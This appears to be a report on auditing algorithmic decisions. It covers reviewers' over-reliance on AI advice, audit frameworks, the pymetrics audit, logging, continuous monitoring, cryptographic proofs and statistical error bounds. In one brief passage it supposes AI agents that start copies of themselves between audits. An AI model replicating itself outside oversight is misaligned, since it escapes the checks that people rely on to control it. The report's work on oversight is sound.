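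A third of the professionals received no advice. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored sex and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Even when a model's recommendation clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely above chance. They followed the fair model no more often than the generic one, and most would have earned more by following either model's recommendations.

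The advice still changed who got chosen, so reviewers can pass on a tool's bias even when they ignore most of its advice. Without advice, the professionals favoured women. The fair model removed that preference, and the generic model turned it into a preference for men. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, and the fair model did not remove nationality bias.

Gaudeul's applicants differed in education, income and interview score, which gave the professionals their own reasons to choose one over another, while Wilson's participants had almost none. The two results are consistent if people rely on a tool mostly when they have no firm view of their own. In hiring, that probably applies to the many applicants who are neither clearly strong nor clearly weak.

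### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical experiments are easier to score because a diagnosis can be plainly wrong. In a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 clinicians read descriptions of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. According to Physician's Weekly, each clinician assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one.

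Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that the standard model, with explanations of its predictions, raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while the biased model lowered it by 11.3. Explanations did not undo the harm, even though they revealed the fault. They highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A vendor that offers explanations has therefore not shown that reviewers will notice the model's errors.

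Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. These figures don't show how often the radiologists would have erred without a suggestion.

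Pathologists were harder to sway in the experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. They moved across a 25 per cent threshold to agree with the advice in only 67 of 560 assessments. The advice corrected an error in 29 of those cases and made a correct answer wrong in 38, so at this threshold it did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure did not make the pathologists accept wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

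### Advice from language models

Doctors have not reliably made better decisions with a language model's advice, even though the advice comes in fluent prose and they can question it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either their usual resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median diagnostic score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a better one would not have helped physicians who missed most of the benefit GPT-4 could offer.

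A later trial tested the opposite failure, accepting a model's wrong advice. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult GPT-4o. Half received error-free suggestions, and half received suggestions to which the researchers had added clinically significant errors. About 70 per cent consulted the model, and the physicians who saw flawed suggestions scored significantly lower.

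In real clinics, the evidence of over-reliance is weaker. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial, compared the notes doctors wrote after consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A program used to distinguish the two sets of notes did little better than guessing, and the researchers concluded that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also look alike if the doctors' own assessments usually matched the chatbot's, and the trial doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

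### When review works

The best evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's errors comes from a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff decided which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A software fault made their tool show some wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. The staff also had other information, such as what the caller had said, and could notice when a score didn't fit.

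Wilson's experiment did not meet that condition, because the CVs gave no reason to prefer one qualified candidate over another. The condition also helps clarify when explanations are useful. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance if they make it easier to check the answer than to solve the problem alone. A lending officer can quickly check a stated income against a payslip, while a doctor who doubts an X-ray reading more or less has to read the X-ray again.

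The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong labels when they had a more favourable attitude to AI, and also when a correction took extra work. An employer creates the same problem if its hiring tool lets a recruiter approve a rejection with one click but requires a written reason to override it.

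Deployers can also reduce over-reliance by having reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's, but this takes up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. A deployer could do this only for a random sample of cases, which would also give an auditor useful data.

The effect of advice also depends on the reviewer's experience. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of that gain. The mammogram study shows that beginners are also the most easily misled by bad advice, so a deployer can't choose reviewers only by how much they improve with a working tool.

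### What an auditor should measure

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it is hard to interpret without knowing which recommendations were wrong. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations to approve or reject, and 50 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 10 of those and accepts everything else. The other 40 errors remain, so 4 per cent of final decisions are wrong, even though the reviewer agrees with the system 99 per cent of the time. High agreement is therefore not a good argument for letting the system decide alone. The table compares this reviewer, A, with two others.

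| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations corrected, of 50 | Right recommendations changed, of 950 | Override rate | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1% | 4% |
| B | 0 | 10 | 1% | 6% |
| C | 40 | 30 | 7% | 4% |

Reviewers A and B have the same override rate, but A removes errors and B adds them. Reviewer C catches four times as many errors as A but has the same final error rate, because C also changes 30 correct decisions to wrong ones.

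An auditor therefore needs two agreement rates, one for cases where the system is right and one for cases where it is wrong. Write $e$ for the system's error rate, $a_r$ for the reviewer's agreement when the system is right and $a_w$ for agreement when it is wrong. For yes-or-no decisions,

$$\text{final error rate} = e\,a_w + (1-e)(1-a_r)$$

For reviewer A, this is $0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0 = 0.04$. Review lowers the error rate only if

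$$\frac{1-a_w}{1-a_r} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

The left side is the reviewer's chance of overriding a wrong recommendation divided by their chance of overriding a right one. If the system errs in 5 per cent of cases, this ratio must be more than 19 for the reviewer to improve on the system. If it errs in 30 per cent, as in the later part of the mammogram study, a ratio a little over 2 is enough. So the more accurate the system, the more discerning a reviewer must be to improve on it. The formula counts all errors equally, but an auditor may want to give more weight to some, such as a missed case of sepsis.

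The formula also shows why published rates of over-reliance are hard to compare. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports a rate of about 7 per cent, which is the 38 spoiled answers divided by all 560 assessments. Many of those assessments came with correct advice, which could not have misled anyone, so the share of wrong suggestions that changed a correct answer must be higher.

In everyday work, an auditor usually doesn't know which recommendations are wrong. The auditor can therefore add cases with a known wrong recommendation to the reviewer's normal queue, making sure that none can affect a real applicant or patient. If the reviewer catches 10 of 50 planted errors, the detection rate is 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 11 points either way. At that rate, the tool is operating almost autonomously, because the reviewer misses most of its errors.

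Planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones. A CV from a candidate with no relevant experience tests whether the reviewer is paying attention, but not whether they would notice a good applicant with an unusual career. The auditor should also plant correct recommendations that look odd, because a reviewer who knows about the test could otherwise catch every error by overriding anything unusual. The auditor can also run a matched test on the reviewer by changing only the name on a planted error, to see whether they correct wrongful rejections more often for applicants of one race than another. Gaudeul and colleagues likewise recommend reviewing overrides for bias, since reviewers can introduce prejudice when they override the system.

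Measuring the time reviewers spend on each case is an easier check. A recruiter who approves 400 proposals in a four-hour morning spends 36 seconds on each, and very short times are good evidence that nobody read the file. Wilson's participants had about a minute for each qualified CV and still followed the tool, so allowing that much time does not guarantee independent judgment. The doctors in Goh's trial spent nine minutes on a case and still gained little from the model, so a long time is much weaker evidence that the review was effective.

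Even accurate agreement rates can't tell an auditor whether reviewers deferred to the system or reached the same conclusion themselves. A reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake unaided. The auditor needs the sample of cases in which reviewers decided before seeing the system's recommendation, and can then count how often they changed their decision and how often the change was an improvement.

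### Human oversight as a legal safeguard

Many laws are written on the assumption that human review works. Gaudeul and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight to limit risks to fundamental rights, and the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions.

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that they rest on an untested assumption that people can spot a system's errors and correct them. The evidence suggests that people can't. Green argued that requiring oversight also does harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. An agency can answer criticism of a tool by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, that person can take the blame for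 a fault that the vendor built in.

Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show by experiment that its proposed form of oversight works, and track overrides after adoption. He does not conclude that agencies should remove people and let the systems run. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the AI Act for the German research institute ZEW, similarly argues that nobody should rely on oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm.

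Defenders of oversight can reply that the policies fail because deployers implement them badly. Hindi (2025), in *Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, reports that Green himself told the Financial Times that reviewers often have tight schedules and many cases. They might do the job if they had training, a manageable workload and real authority to refuse. Wilson and colleagues take a version of this view. They want to keep people in the process for their flexibility and moral judgment, and to teach them when to distrust a tool.

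The experiments provide only modest evidence that training helps. The physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when the model's suggestions contained errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so the training may have prevented greater harm. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work in which trained physicians appeared to benefit more from language models, but using good advice well is a different skill from rejecting bad advice. Some of Wilson's participants took a test of unconscious racial associations before choosing candidates, and this shifted their choices against the usual stereotypes by about 13 per cent, though none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. For low-status jobs, the shift also meant choosing fewer Asian candidates, so it was not simply a gain in fairness.

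The evidence for giving reviewers lighter workloads is somewhat better. The labelling experiment shows that people correct more when correcting is easy. The pathologists made smaller errors without time pressure, but they accepted wrong advice just as often, so extra time alone won't fix over-reliance.

Formal authority to reject a system's advice is clearly not enough, because participants in the hiring, lending and diagnosis experiments could all refuse advice and many followed bad advice anyway. That authority may be weaker at work. In interviews after the lending and hiring experiment, professionals told Gaudeul and colleagues that they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Only 13 volunteers took part in the interviews, but none of them had to explain an override to a manager, as an employee might.

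Green therefore has the stronger argument about group bias. Training and time can help a reviewer recognise a bad recommendation, but they can't reveal a skew that exists only across hundreds of acceptable ones. An employer needs selection rates or matched tests to detect that skew, however good its recruiters are. But Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too sweeping when applied to errors in single cases. The hotline staff, who had independent information, caught many such errors from a fault that produced visibly odd scores.

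A deployer can find out whether its reviewers work as a safeguard by comparing three sets of decisions on the same cases: the system's, the reviewers' without it, and the reviewers' with it. If the reviewers using the system do no better than the system alone, they are not working as a safeguard. Kaya and Bogers (2026) observe that few hiring studies compare the fairness of all three, so an employer that relies on its recruiters to correct a tool will usually have to run the comparison itself.

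## Inspection of documents, data, models and logs

An auditor who sees only a system's results can show that it treats groups differently but usually has to guess why, and inspection can supply the reason. A design document listing cost as the target would have led an auditor to the fault in the hospital care-management model before the hospital scored any patients. An auditor reading source code would find a rule that rejects women over 55, like the one US regulators alleged in iTutor's software, while someone running matched tests would find it only if they varied age.

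*Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between what developers disclose and what auditors find out with the access they get. An auditor who has only the developers' description of the training data has to rely on its accuracy, while one with access to the database or the model can run experiments and check the description. An audit based only on disclosed documents is cheaper, but it repeats any mistakes they contain.

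### A staged audit inside the company

The internal audit framework of Raji and colleagues has five stages, each with its own documents.

| Stage | What the audit team does | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Reviews the intended use and whom it could harm | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Finds out who built each part and interviews them | Map of the people involved, interview findings |
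| Artifact collection | Gathers records of the data and model, and chases missing ones | Checklist, datasheets, model cards |
| Testing | Tries to make the product fail and ranks the risks | Test results, risk chart |
| Reflection | Compares the results with the company's principles | Plan for fixing problems, design history, summary report |

A model card describes what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups. A datasheet describes a dataset, including how it was collected. From the mapping stage on, the team keeps a list of ways the product could fail, a method borrowed from aerospace engineering. The team rates each failure by likelihood and severity, and tests the most serious risks first.

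Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with two invented products. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. Although the booth seems harmless, in the mapping stage the team identifies people it might exclude, such as autistic customers and people from cultures where smiling in photographs is less common. The datasheet then shows that about 78 per cent of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under. The team can recommend retraining the model on more varied data and then approve the launch.

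The other product screens reports of child abuse. A false positive could separate a family and a false negative could leave a child injured or dead, so the company may delay the project or cancel it. The documents record the risk behind that decision, so an outside auditor can later trace the company's reasoning.

Raji and colleagues don't tell engineers how close to equal a model's performance across groups has to be, which is a difficult decision. Benbouzid and colleagues also doubt that the framework can establish whether a system is really ethical, since the company defines its own principles. The two example products are hypothetical, so they illustrate the method but are no evidence that it catches faults ordinary engineering would miss.

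### Checking written claims against fixed criteria

An outside auditor can use a company's internal documents. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* proposes a "criterion audit", modelled on financial audits. The auditor first translates a law or standard into conditions that evidence can clearly meet or fail. The company submits documents for each condition, and the auditor checks whether they are sufficient and true. The auditor then publishes a report stating which conditions the system met, and certifies the overall result.

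The framework's designers all work for BABL AI, the firm that audited pymetrics' product for Harver, so they have a commercial interest in such audits. They applied the method to New York City's law on hiring tools and derived 14 criteria. Eight concern the analysis of selection rates, three concern who in the company is responsible for bias, and three concern the company's assessment of risks. For example, the company has to justify what it counts as a positive outcome, since interview rates and hiring rates can lead to different results. It must also show that the person responsible for bias has enough influence to change the product.

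Auditors can use findings from one part of the audit to check another. For example, if the risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, the auditor checking the selection rates should ask whether the company counted every candidate the tool listed as "selected", or only those a recruiter was likely to see.

To verify a document, the auditor might read official messages or watch an employee repeat a calculation. The auditor normally doesn't run separate tests of the system. One reason the framework gives is that auditors may not be independent judges of their own tests. But an auditor who checks only the company's tests is unlikely to find a problem the company never tested for. The framework acknowledges that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping.

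### What the pymetrics auditors saw

The vendor pymetrics opened its code to outsiders in the summer of 2020. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues) describes how a team from Northeastern University tested the company's claim that every model it released satisfied the four-fifths rule.

Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, which received all the money before the team delivered its findings. A contract fixed the scope in advance. The auditors agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or examine groups defined by both race and sex, such as Black women. They also did not investigate whether the games predict performance at work. In return, they could publish negative results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem, and they kept their test methods secret from the company.

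The auditors received the working files for seven completed models, along with a blank template. Pymetrics had picked five at random from recent clients and included a sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. The seventh came with its full data, and the auditors spent most of their time on it. They investigated five questions.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Yes, for five racial and ethnic groups and two sexes |
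| Do the models use race or sex as inputs? | No, only the bias test uses them |
| Can manipulated training data get a biased model past the test? | The auditors tried and failed |
| Do safeguards exist against staff mistakes? | Yes, a checklist of over 100 questions and review by a second data scientist |
| Does the preparation of the data distort the test? | Not enough to change the result |

The last finding, which took the most analysis, concerned missing data. When a player skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median value for all players. The auditors found that some racial groups had more missing data than others and that groups often played differently, so the median could be a better estimate for some groups than for others. They repeated the bias test with more accurate ways of filling the gaps, and the model still passed.

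The auditors concluded that pymetrics passed. Four of the eight people who wrote the paper worked for pymetrics, although it states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results. The university team also published its own report. Wilson and colleagues removed the section on model training from that report at the company's request and referred readers to a version without the trade secrets.

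### Why a pass did not predict the hiring records

Bommasani and colleagues later found adverse impact against Black applicants in about a tenth of the positions they tested, yet they cite the 2021 audit as support for pymetrics' claim that it corrects its models before release. The two results can both be true because pymetrics tested each model on a reference group before release, while the hiring records cover the people who actually applied for each job. The reference group typically had more than 10,000 past players, with equal numbers from each racial group.

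Suppose a model recommends 80 per cent of quick players and 40 per cent of careful ones. The table shows how the same model can pass on the reference group and fail on the applicants.

| | Quick players in group A | Quick players in group B | Recommended from A | Recommended from B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 50% | 40% | 60% | 56% | 0.93 |
| Applicants for one job | 70% | 20% | 68% | 48% | 0.71 |

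The auditors had anticipated this problem. They wrote that they could not directly check whether the reference group resembled future applicants, because it contained only people who had applied to earlier clients and had chosen to state their race. The company reassured them by saying that it later tested released models on real applicants and replaced any that failed, but this testing was outside the scope of the audit.

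In hindsight, it was probably the most important part to examine. The hiring records show that a sound check before release was not enough to prevent adverse impact afterwards. Whether the later tests failed is unclear from these records, because they would still include recommendations from a model that pymetrics withdrew after a few months. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* had concluded from early audits of hiring systems that auditing alone will not produce accountability.

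### Searching for a less discriminatory model

With access to data and code, an auditor can also look for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a fairer model that works about as well. A plaintiff in a US discrimination case may have to prove that such an alternative exists.

To search for one, the auditor retrains the model many times, changing its inputs or settings. A common approach adds a penalty for disparity to the usual training goal. For a model $m$ with prediction error $L(m)$ and a gap between groups $D(m)$, training then minimises

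$$L(m) + \lambda D(m)$$

With $\lambda$ at zero, this is ordinary training. Raising $\lambda$ puts more weight on keeping the gap small. The finished model does not need race as an input, because the penalty applies only during training. The auditor then plots each version's accuracy against its disparity. A hypothetical lender might get these results, where a higher AUROC means the model ranks borrowers more accurately.

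| Model | AUROC | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.800 | 0.72 |
| Version A | 0.800 | 0.76 |
| Version B | 0.795 | 0.82 |
| Version C | 0.770 | 0.90 |
| Version D | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Version A is as accurate as the current model and has a smaller disparity, so the lender has little reason to refuse it. D is worse than C on both measures, so there is no reason to choose it. The argument will be about B, which satisfies the four-fifths rule but is slightly less accurate.

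The best-known public example ended in a disagreement of this kind. In 2020 the online lender Upstart, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center agreed that the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax would monitor Upstart's lending model. The firm searched for less discriminatory versions of the model, but by its final report in 2024 it and Upstart still had not agreed on how much accuracy a lender should be expected to give up to reduce a disparity.

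Both sides of that question have a reasonable case. If the AUROC of the invented lender's current model moves by 0.01 whenever the lender retrains it on a different sample of borrowers, version B's loss of 0.005 is smaller than the ordinary variation. The lender could have ended up with a model that weak by chance without noticing. But a small average loss over many thousands of loans can still cost a significant amount of money, even if one test cannot detect it. More data would help the parties measure the loss but not decide how large a loss is acceptable, so they should agree on a limit before they search.

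A search through hundreds of model versions will turn up a few that look fair by chance, so the auditor should confirm the best ones on records not used to choose them. For credit models, those records cover only approved borrowers, so a version that would approve different people may do better or worse in use than it does on the records.

Pymetrics did its own limited search for less biased models. Its data scientists were supposed to choose the less biased of two models that predicted equally well. The university team trained alternatives using other ways of filling in missing data, and found none that was fairer or more accurate than the company's model. Wilson and colleagues add that an employer could face a legal dispute if it chose a weaker model to meet a fairness standard that regulators don't require.

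### The argument over access

Casper and colleagues argue against output-only audits partly on grounds of efficiency. An auditor with access to the model itself can calculate which changes to an application would move its score most, instead of trying changes one at a time. Data and documents also help the auditor decide what to test. If the list of inputs includes the applicant's college, for example, the auditor has reason to test how the model scores Black and Hispanic applicants.

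Companies have legitimate reasons to refuse inspection. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) notes that examining a model's internal numbers could expose trade secrets or personal data, and that disclosing training data may breach privacy law or contracts. A stolen model is also easier to copy or attack.

Casper and colleagues answer that technical, physical and legal safeguards can reduce these risks. The pymetrics audit used several of them. The auditors did all their analysis on a virtual computer supplied by the company, pymetrics removed clients' names from the files, and the lead auditor signed an agreement not to compete with the company. This suggests that secrecy is a better reason to set conditions on access than to refuse it. But the arrangement worked because pymetrics wanted the audit, and an unwilling company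 might use the same conditions to obstruct one.

Some companies offer explanations instead of access. Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input contributed to a particular decision, and might attribute a rejected loan mainly to the applicant's debts. These estimates can help an auditor find an input worth investigating, but they describe only how the model used its inputs, not why the inputs differ between groups. If women in the data have shorter credit histories because banks put mortgages in their husbands' names, the tools can show that a short history contributed to a rejection, but not why the history was short.

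Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, write that a company can afterwards choose an explanation that makes its model look less biased. They want lenders to publish a diagram in advance showing the routes by which sex could affect a decision and which of those routes are acceptable. An auditor then estimates how many decisions would change if the applicant's sex had an effect only through the unacceptable routes.

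A test of this measure used 10,000 simulated loan applicants. With direct discrimination built into the simulation, the measure showed that 43 per cent of decisions would change. When the diagram left out the discriminatory route, the figure fell to 1 per cent and the audit missed the discrimination. The result depends on the assumptions in the diagram, which critics can challenge if it is published.

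Auditors with enough access may not need explanation tools such as LIME and SHAP. The pymetrics auditors used neither. The models were simple enough to interpret directly, with 64 inputs in the code they examined.

### What a log has to record

Documents describe how a system should work. To find out what happened to a particular applicant, an auditor needs a log, and many logs are too thin to reconstruct a decision. The record of each decision should contain at least:

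- the information as the applicant gave it, and any values the software changed or filled in
- the exact version of the model, with its settings and cut-off, and the full instructions if it is a language model
- the model's output and the time it was produced
- what a human reviewer saw, what they changed and when
- the final decision.

Any omission from a log can make a dispute impossible to resolve. If a police department did not record its confidence threshold, nobody could say whether a false face match came from the default setting. If pymetrics kept only its cleaned data, an auditor could not tell that an applicant had skipped part of a game and received the median score. A log should also record applicants' race and sex, where they have stated them, so that an auditor can calculate selection rates for each group. This information should be stored separately from the model's inputs.

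An auditor can check whether a log is complete by choosing 50 old decisions at random and trying to reproduce them. A simple credit model should return the same scores, but a language model may give a different answer the second time, so keeping its original output is even more important.

Developers appear to neglect fairness when they decide what to record. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) examined 85 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and counted 5,733 uses of software tools for responsible AI. Privacy tools accounted for 89.3 per cent and fairness tools for 2.1 per cent, and the projects' logs generally left out measures of fairness. The researchers chose projects that showed some interest in responsible AI, so the average project may do even less. But public GitHub code may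 not be typical of what banks and hospitals use, and only 22 people answered the researchers' survey of developers.

### Systems that act in several steps

Logs matter more when a system takes several actions before reaching a decision. A lending agent, for example, might request a credit report, read a payslip, calculate the applicant's income and then reject the loan. If it misreads the payslip, the rejection may look reasonable given the wrong income. An auditor who sees only the application and the result would have no sign of the error.

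Small error rates also add up over many steps. If each of ten steps is right 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, all ten are right in $0.99^{10}$, or about 90 per cent, of cases. To find the faulty step, the auditor needs a record of every action, including which tool the agent used, what it sent, what came back and what it did next. Running the agent again is a poor substitute because it may take different steps.

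Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, argue that occasional document-based audits cannot keep up with AI systems that can use new tools and even start copies of themselves between audits. They point to computer security, where companies moved from periodic checklists to constant monitoring. Their framework breaks a general claim, such as "a person oversees important decisions", into specific checks that software can mark as passed or failed. The software repeats the checks as new evidence arrives and combines the results for each system and for the whole organisation.

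For the lending agent, one check might confirm that every rejection has a payslip on file and that the income used in the decision matches the payslip. Another might compare approval rates between groups each week and alert an auditor if the ratio falls below 0.8. Continuous auditing of this kind could have shortened the time a pymetrics model with adverse impact stayed in use.

Lupo and colleagues compared 13 existing audit frameworks, including the one by Raji and colleagues, and found that they relied heavily on documents and lacked the automation needed for continuous checks. Their own framework reached the top level, but they had designed the benchmark. They also applied it to a deployment of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which shows that the method can be set up but not that it catches more faults. Continuous checks are also limited to the tests someone has thought to write, so a model that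 predicts cost instead of health could pass a daily accuracy check for years.

Some reviews still need a person. Benbouzid and colleagues recommend that auditors decide in advance what will trigger a new audit, such as a fixed date or the system's use in a new social setting.

### Tamper-evident logs

An organization may show an auditor something other than the system it uses. Cryptography can partly address this problem, and some of the methods are cheap enough for an ordinary lender.

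The simplest check protects the log against undetected changes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a completely different one. Kareem and Çeliktaş create a signed record for each credit decision, containing the applicant's data, the prediction, the reasons for it, the time and the model version. Software hashes each record, combines the hashes in groups of 32, hashes each group, and repeats this until a single hash represents the entire log. It also links that hash to the previous batch's hash.

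If anyone later alters a record, the final hash no longer matches. An auditor can check one decision without downloading the whole log. Three levels of groups of 32 can cover $32^3$, or 32,768, records, so checking one record among 10,000 requires recalculating only three levels of hashes.

Creating and checking the records takes very little computing time. With 32 processes running at once, the prototype created 4,120 records a second. Kareem and Çeliktaş also report a much higher rate for a single process, which is hard to reconcile with that figure, but even the lower rate is far more than most lenders need. Grouping and hashing 10,000 records took about a tenth of a second. Between 99.3 and 99.4 per cent of the records passed verification, and the researchers had caused all the failures deliberately.

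This method protects a record only after the company has signed it, and it assumes that what the company wrote down was true. An outsider should hold a copy of each final hash so that auditors can compare the company's copy with an independent one.

### Proofs about the model

A zero-knowledge proof goes further. It lets a company prove that a particular model produced a particular score without revealing the model. The company first gives the auditor a hash of the approved model, which fixes the model without disclosing it. For each decision the auditor wants to check, the company's software then proves that

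$$C(x, w) = y$$

where $C$ is the calculation, $x$ is what the auditor may see, including the model's hash, $w$ is what stays secret, such as the model's internal numbers, and $y$ is the score. If the company changes the model in any way, even by recalibrating it, the hash changes and the old proofs no longer apply.

Scaramuzza and colleagues measured how long it takes to prove a score on a desktop computer, using two small models, one predicting income and the other credit risk. Calculating a score alone took about five to seven millionths of a second. Proving it took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds, roughly 100,000 times as long, and checking the proof took another 0.15 to 0.33 seconds. Even so, a lender with 10,000 applications a day could prove every decision in about two hours on one such machine.

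They also compared full proofs with cheaper methods. The figures for secure hardware come from earlier studies of image-recognition models.

| Method | What the auditor has to trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prove every decision | The cryptography | 0.4 to 0.7 seconds per decision |
| Prove one decision in 100 | The cryptography and the sampling | 6 to 8 thousandths of a second per decision, on average |
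| Run the model on secure hardware | The hardware and its built-in software | 1.05 to 2.13 times the normal computing time |

Sampling works well if the lender makes many decisions and can't predict which ones the auditor will pick. Suppose a model other than the approved one made 5 per cent of the decisions. If the auditor requests proofs for 100 random decisions out of 10,000, the chance of picking at least one made by the other model is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or about 99 per cent. At the same sampling rate, a lender with 1,000 decisions would supply only ten proofs and the chance would fall to about 40 per cent, so it would have to prove a larger share of its decisions to give the same assurance.

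Proofs are still too slow for large language models. They took about eight seconds for image-recognition models with up to 3.5 million internal numbers, but language models have billions. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite another method that should need less computation because it gives a weaker guarantee, but it still took 22.1 seconds for a single token, or roughly one word, from a model with 7 billion internal numbers. At that speed, a 200-token assessment of a CV would take more than an hour. An employer that screens CVs with a language model will have to rely on secure hardware or signed logs for now.

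The proofs also apply to a slightly rounded version of the model, and the rounding could change the result for an applicant very close to the cut-off. The proofs show only that the approved model made the calculation correctly, so proofs from a discriminatory model would be equally valid.

Even a valid proof does not show that the company is using the approved model to serve customers. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap and suggest several ways to close it. Secure hardware can certify which model is running, or the company can keep a signed log of every model it loads. The company can also link every input and output to the approved model's hash. An auditor could then ask a sample of applicants for their decision letters and check that each one matches a linked record.

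## What statistics allows an audit to conclude

Even with accurate logs and full access, an auditor sees only a limited number of cases, and chance affects which ones. A company can't remove the resulting statistical limits by cooperating more.

### When no errors turn up

Suppose an auditor checks 250 randomly chosen decisions and finds no errors. The system may still make some, because a small sample can easily miss rare errors. If the true error rate is $p$ and errors are independent, the chance that $n$ decisions contain no errors is $(1-p)^n$. With an error rate of 1 per cent, a sample of 250 would contain no errors about 8 per cent of the time.

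The 95 per cent upper bound is the error rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance. To find it, set the formula equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. One review quota in a Utah trial of AI prescription renewals was 250 cases. If all 250 were clean, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent. After 1,250 clean cases it could still be as high as 0.24 per cent, which would mean 2,400 errors a year in a system that makes a million decisions a year.

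Medical researchers have used this "rule of three" for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, used it to plan a group of 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver problems, the true rate would probably be below 2.4 per 1,000. The researchers expected about 16 cases, so they also recruited a comparison group.

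An auditor can also choose the highest acceptable error rate first and then calculate how many cases to check. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact bound, $1-0.05^{1/n}$, which an auditor can solve for $n$. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of language models. Ruling out an error rate of 1 per cent takes 299 cases with no errors, and ruling out 0.1 per cent takes about 2,995. A hospital that wanted to rule out an error rate of one in 10,000 would need about 30,000.

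The bound covers only errors that the checker would notice. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study with no recorded harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If reviewers catch only 20 per cent of errors, 250 apparently clean cases provide about as much evidence as 50 cases checked perfectly, and the bound rises from 1.2 to 6 per cent. An auditor can estimate the catch rate by planting known errors in the reviewers' queue, and without such a test can only guess at the correction.

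Each group of patients also needs its own bound. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, applies the rule separately to groups defined by age or sex. If 50 of the 250 patients are over 80, the result is consistent with an error rate of 6 per cent among them. If the vendor updates the model halfway through, the earlier cases are evidence about the old version, which is no longer in use.

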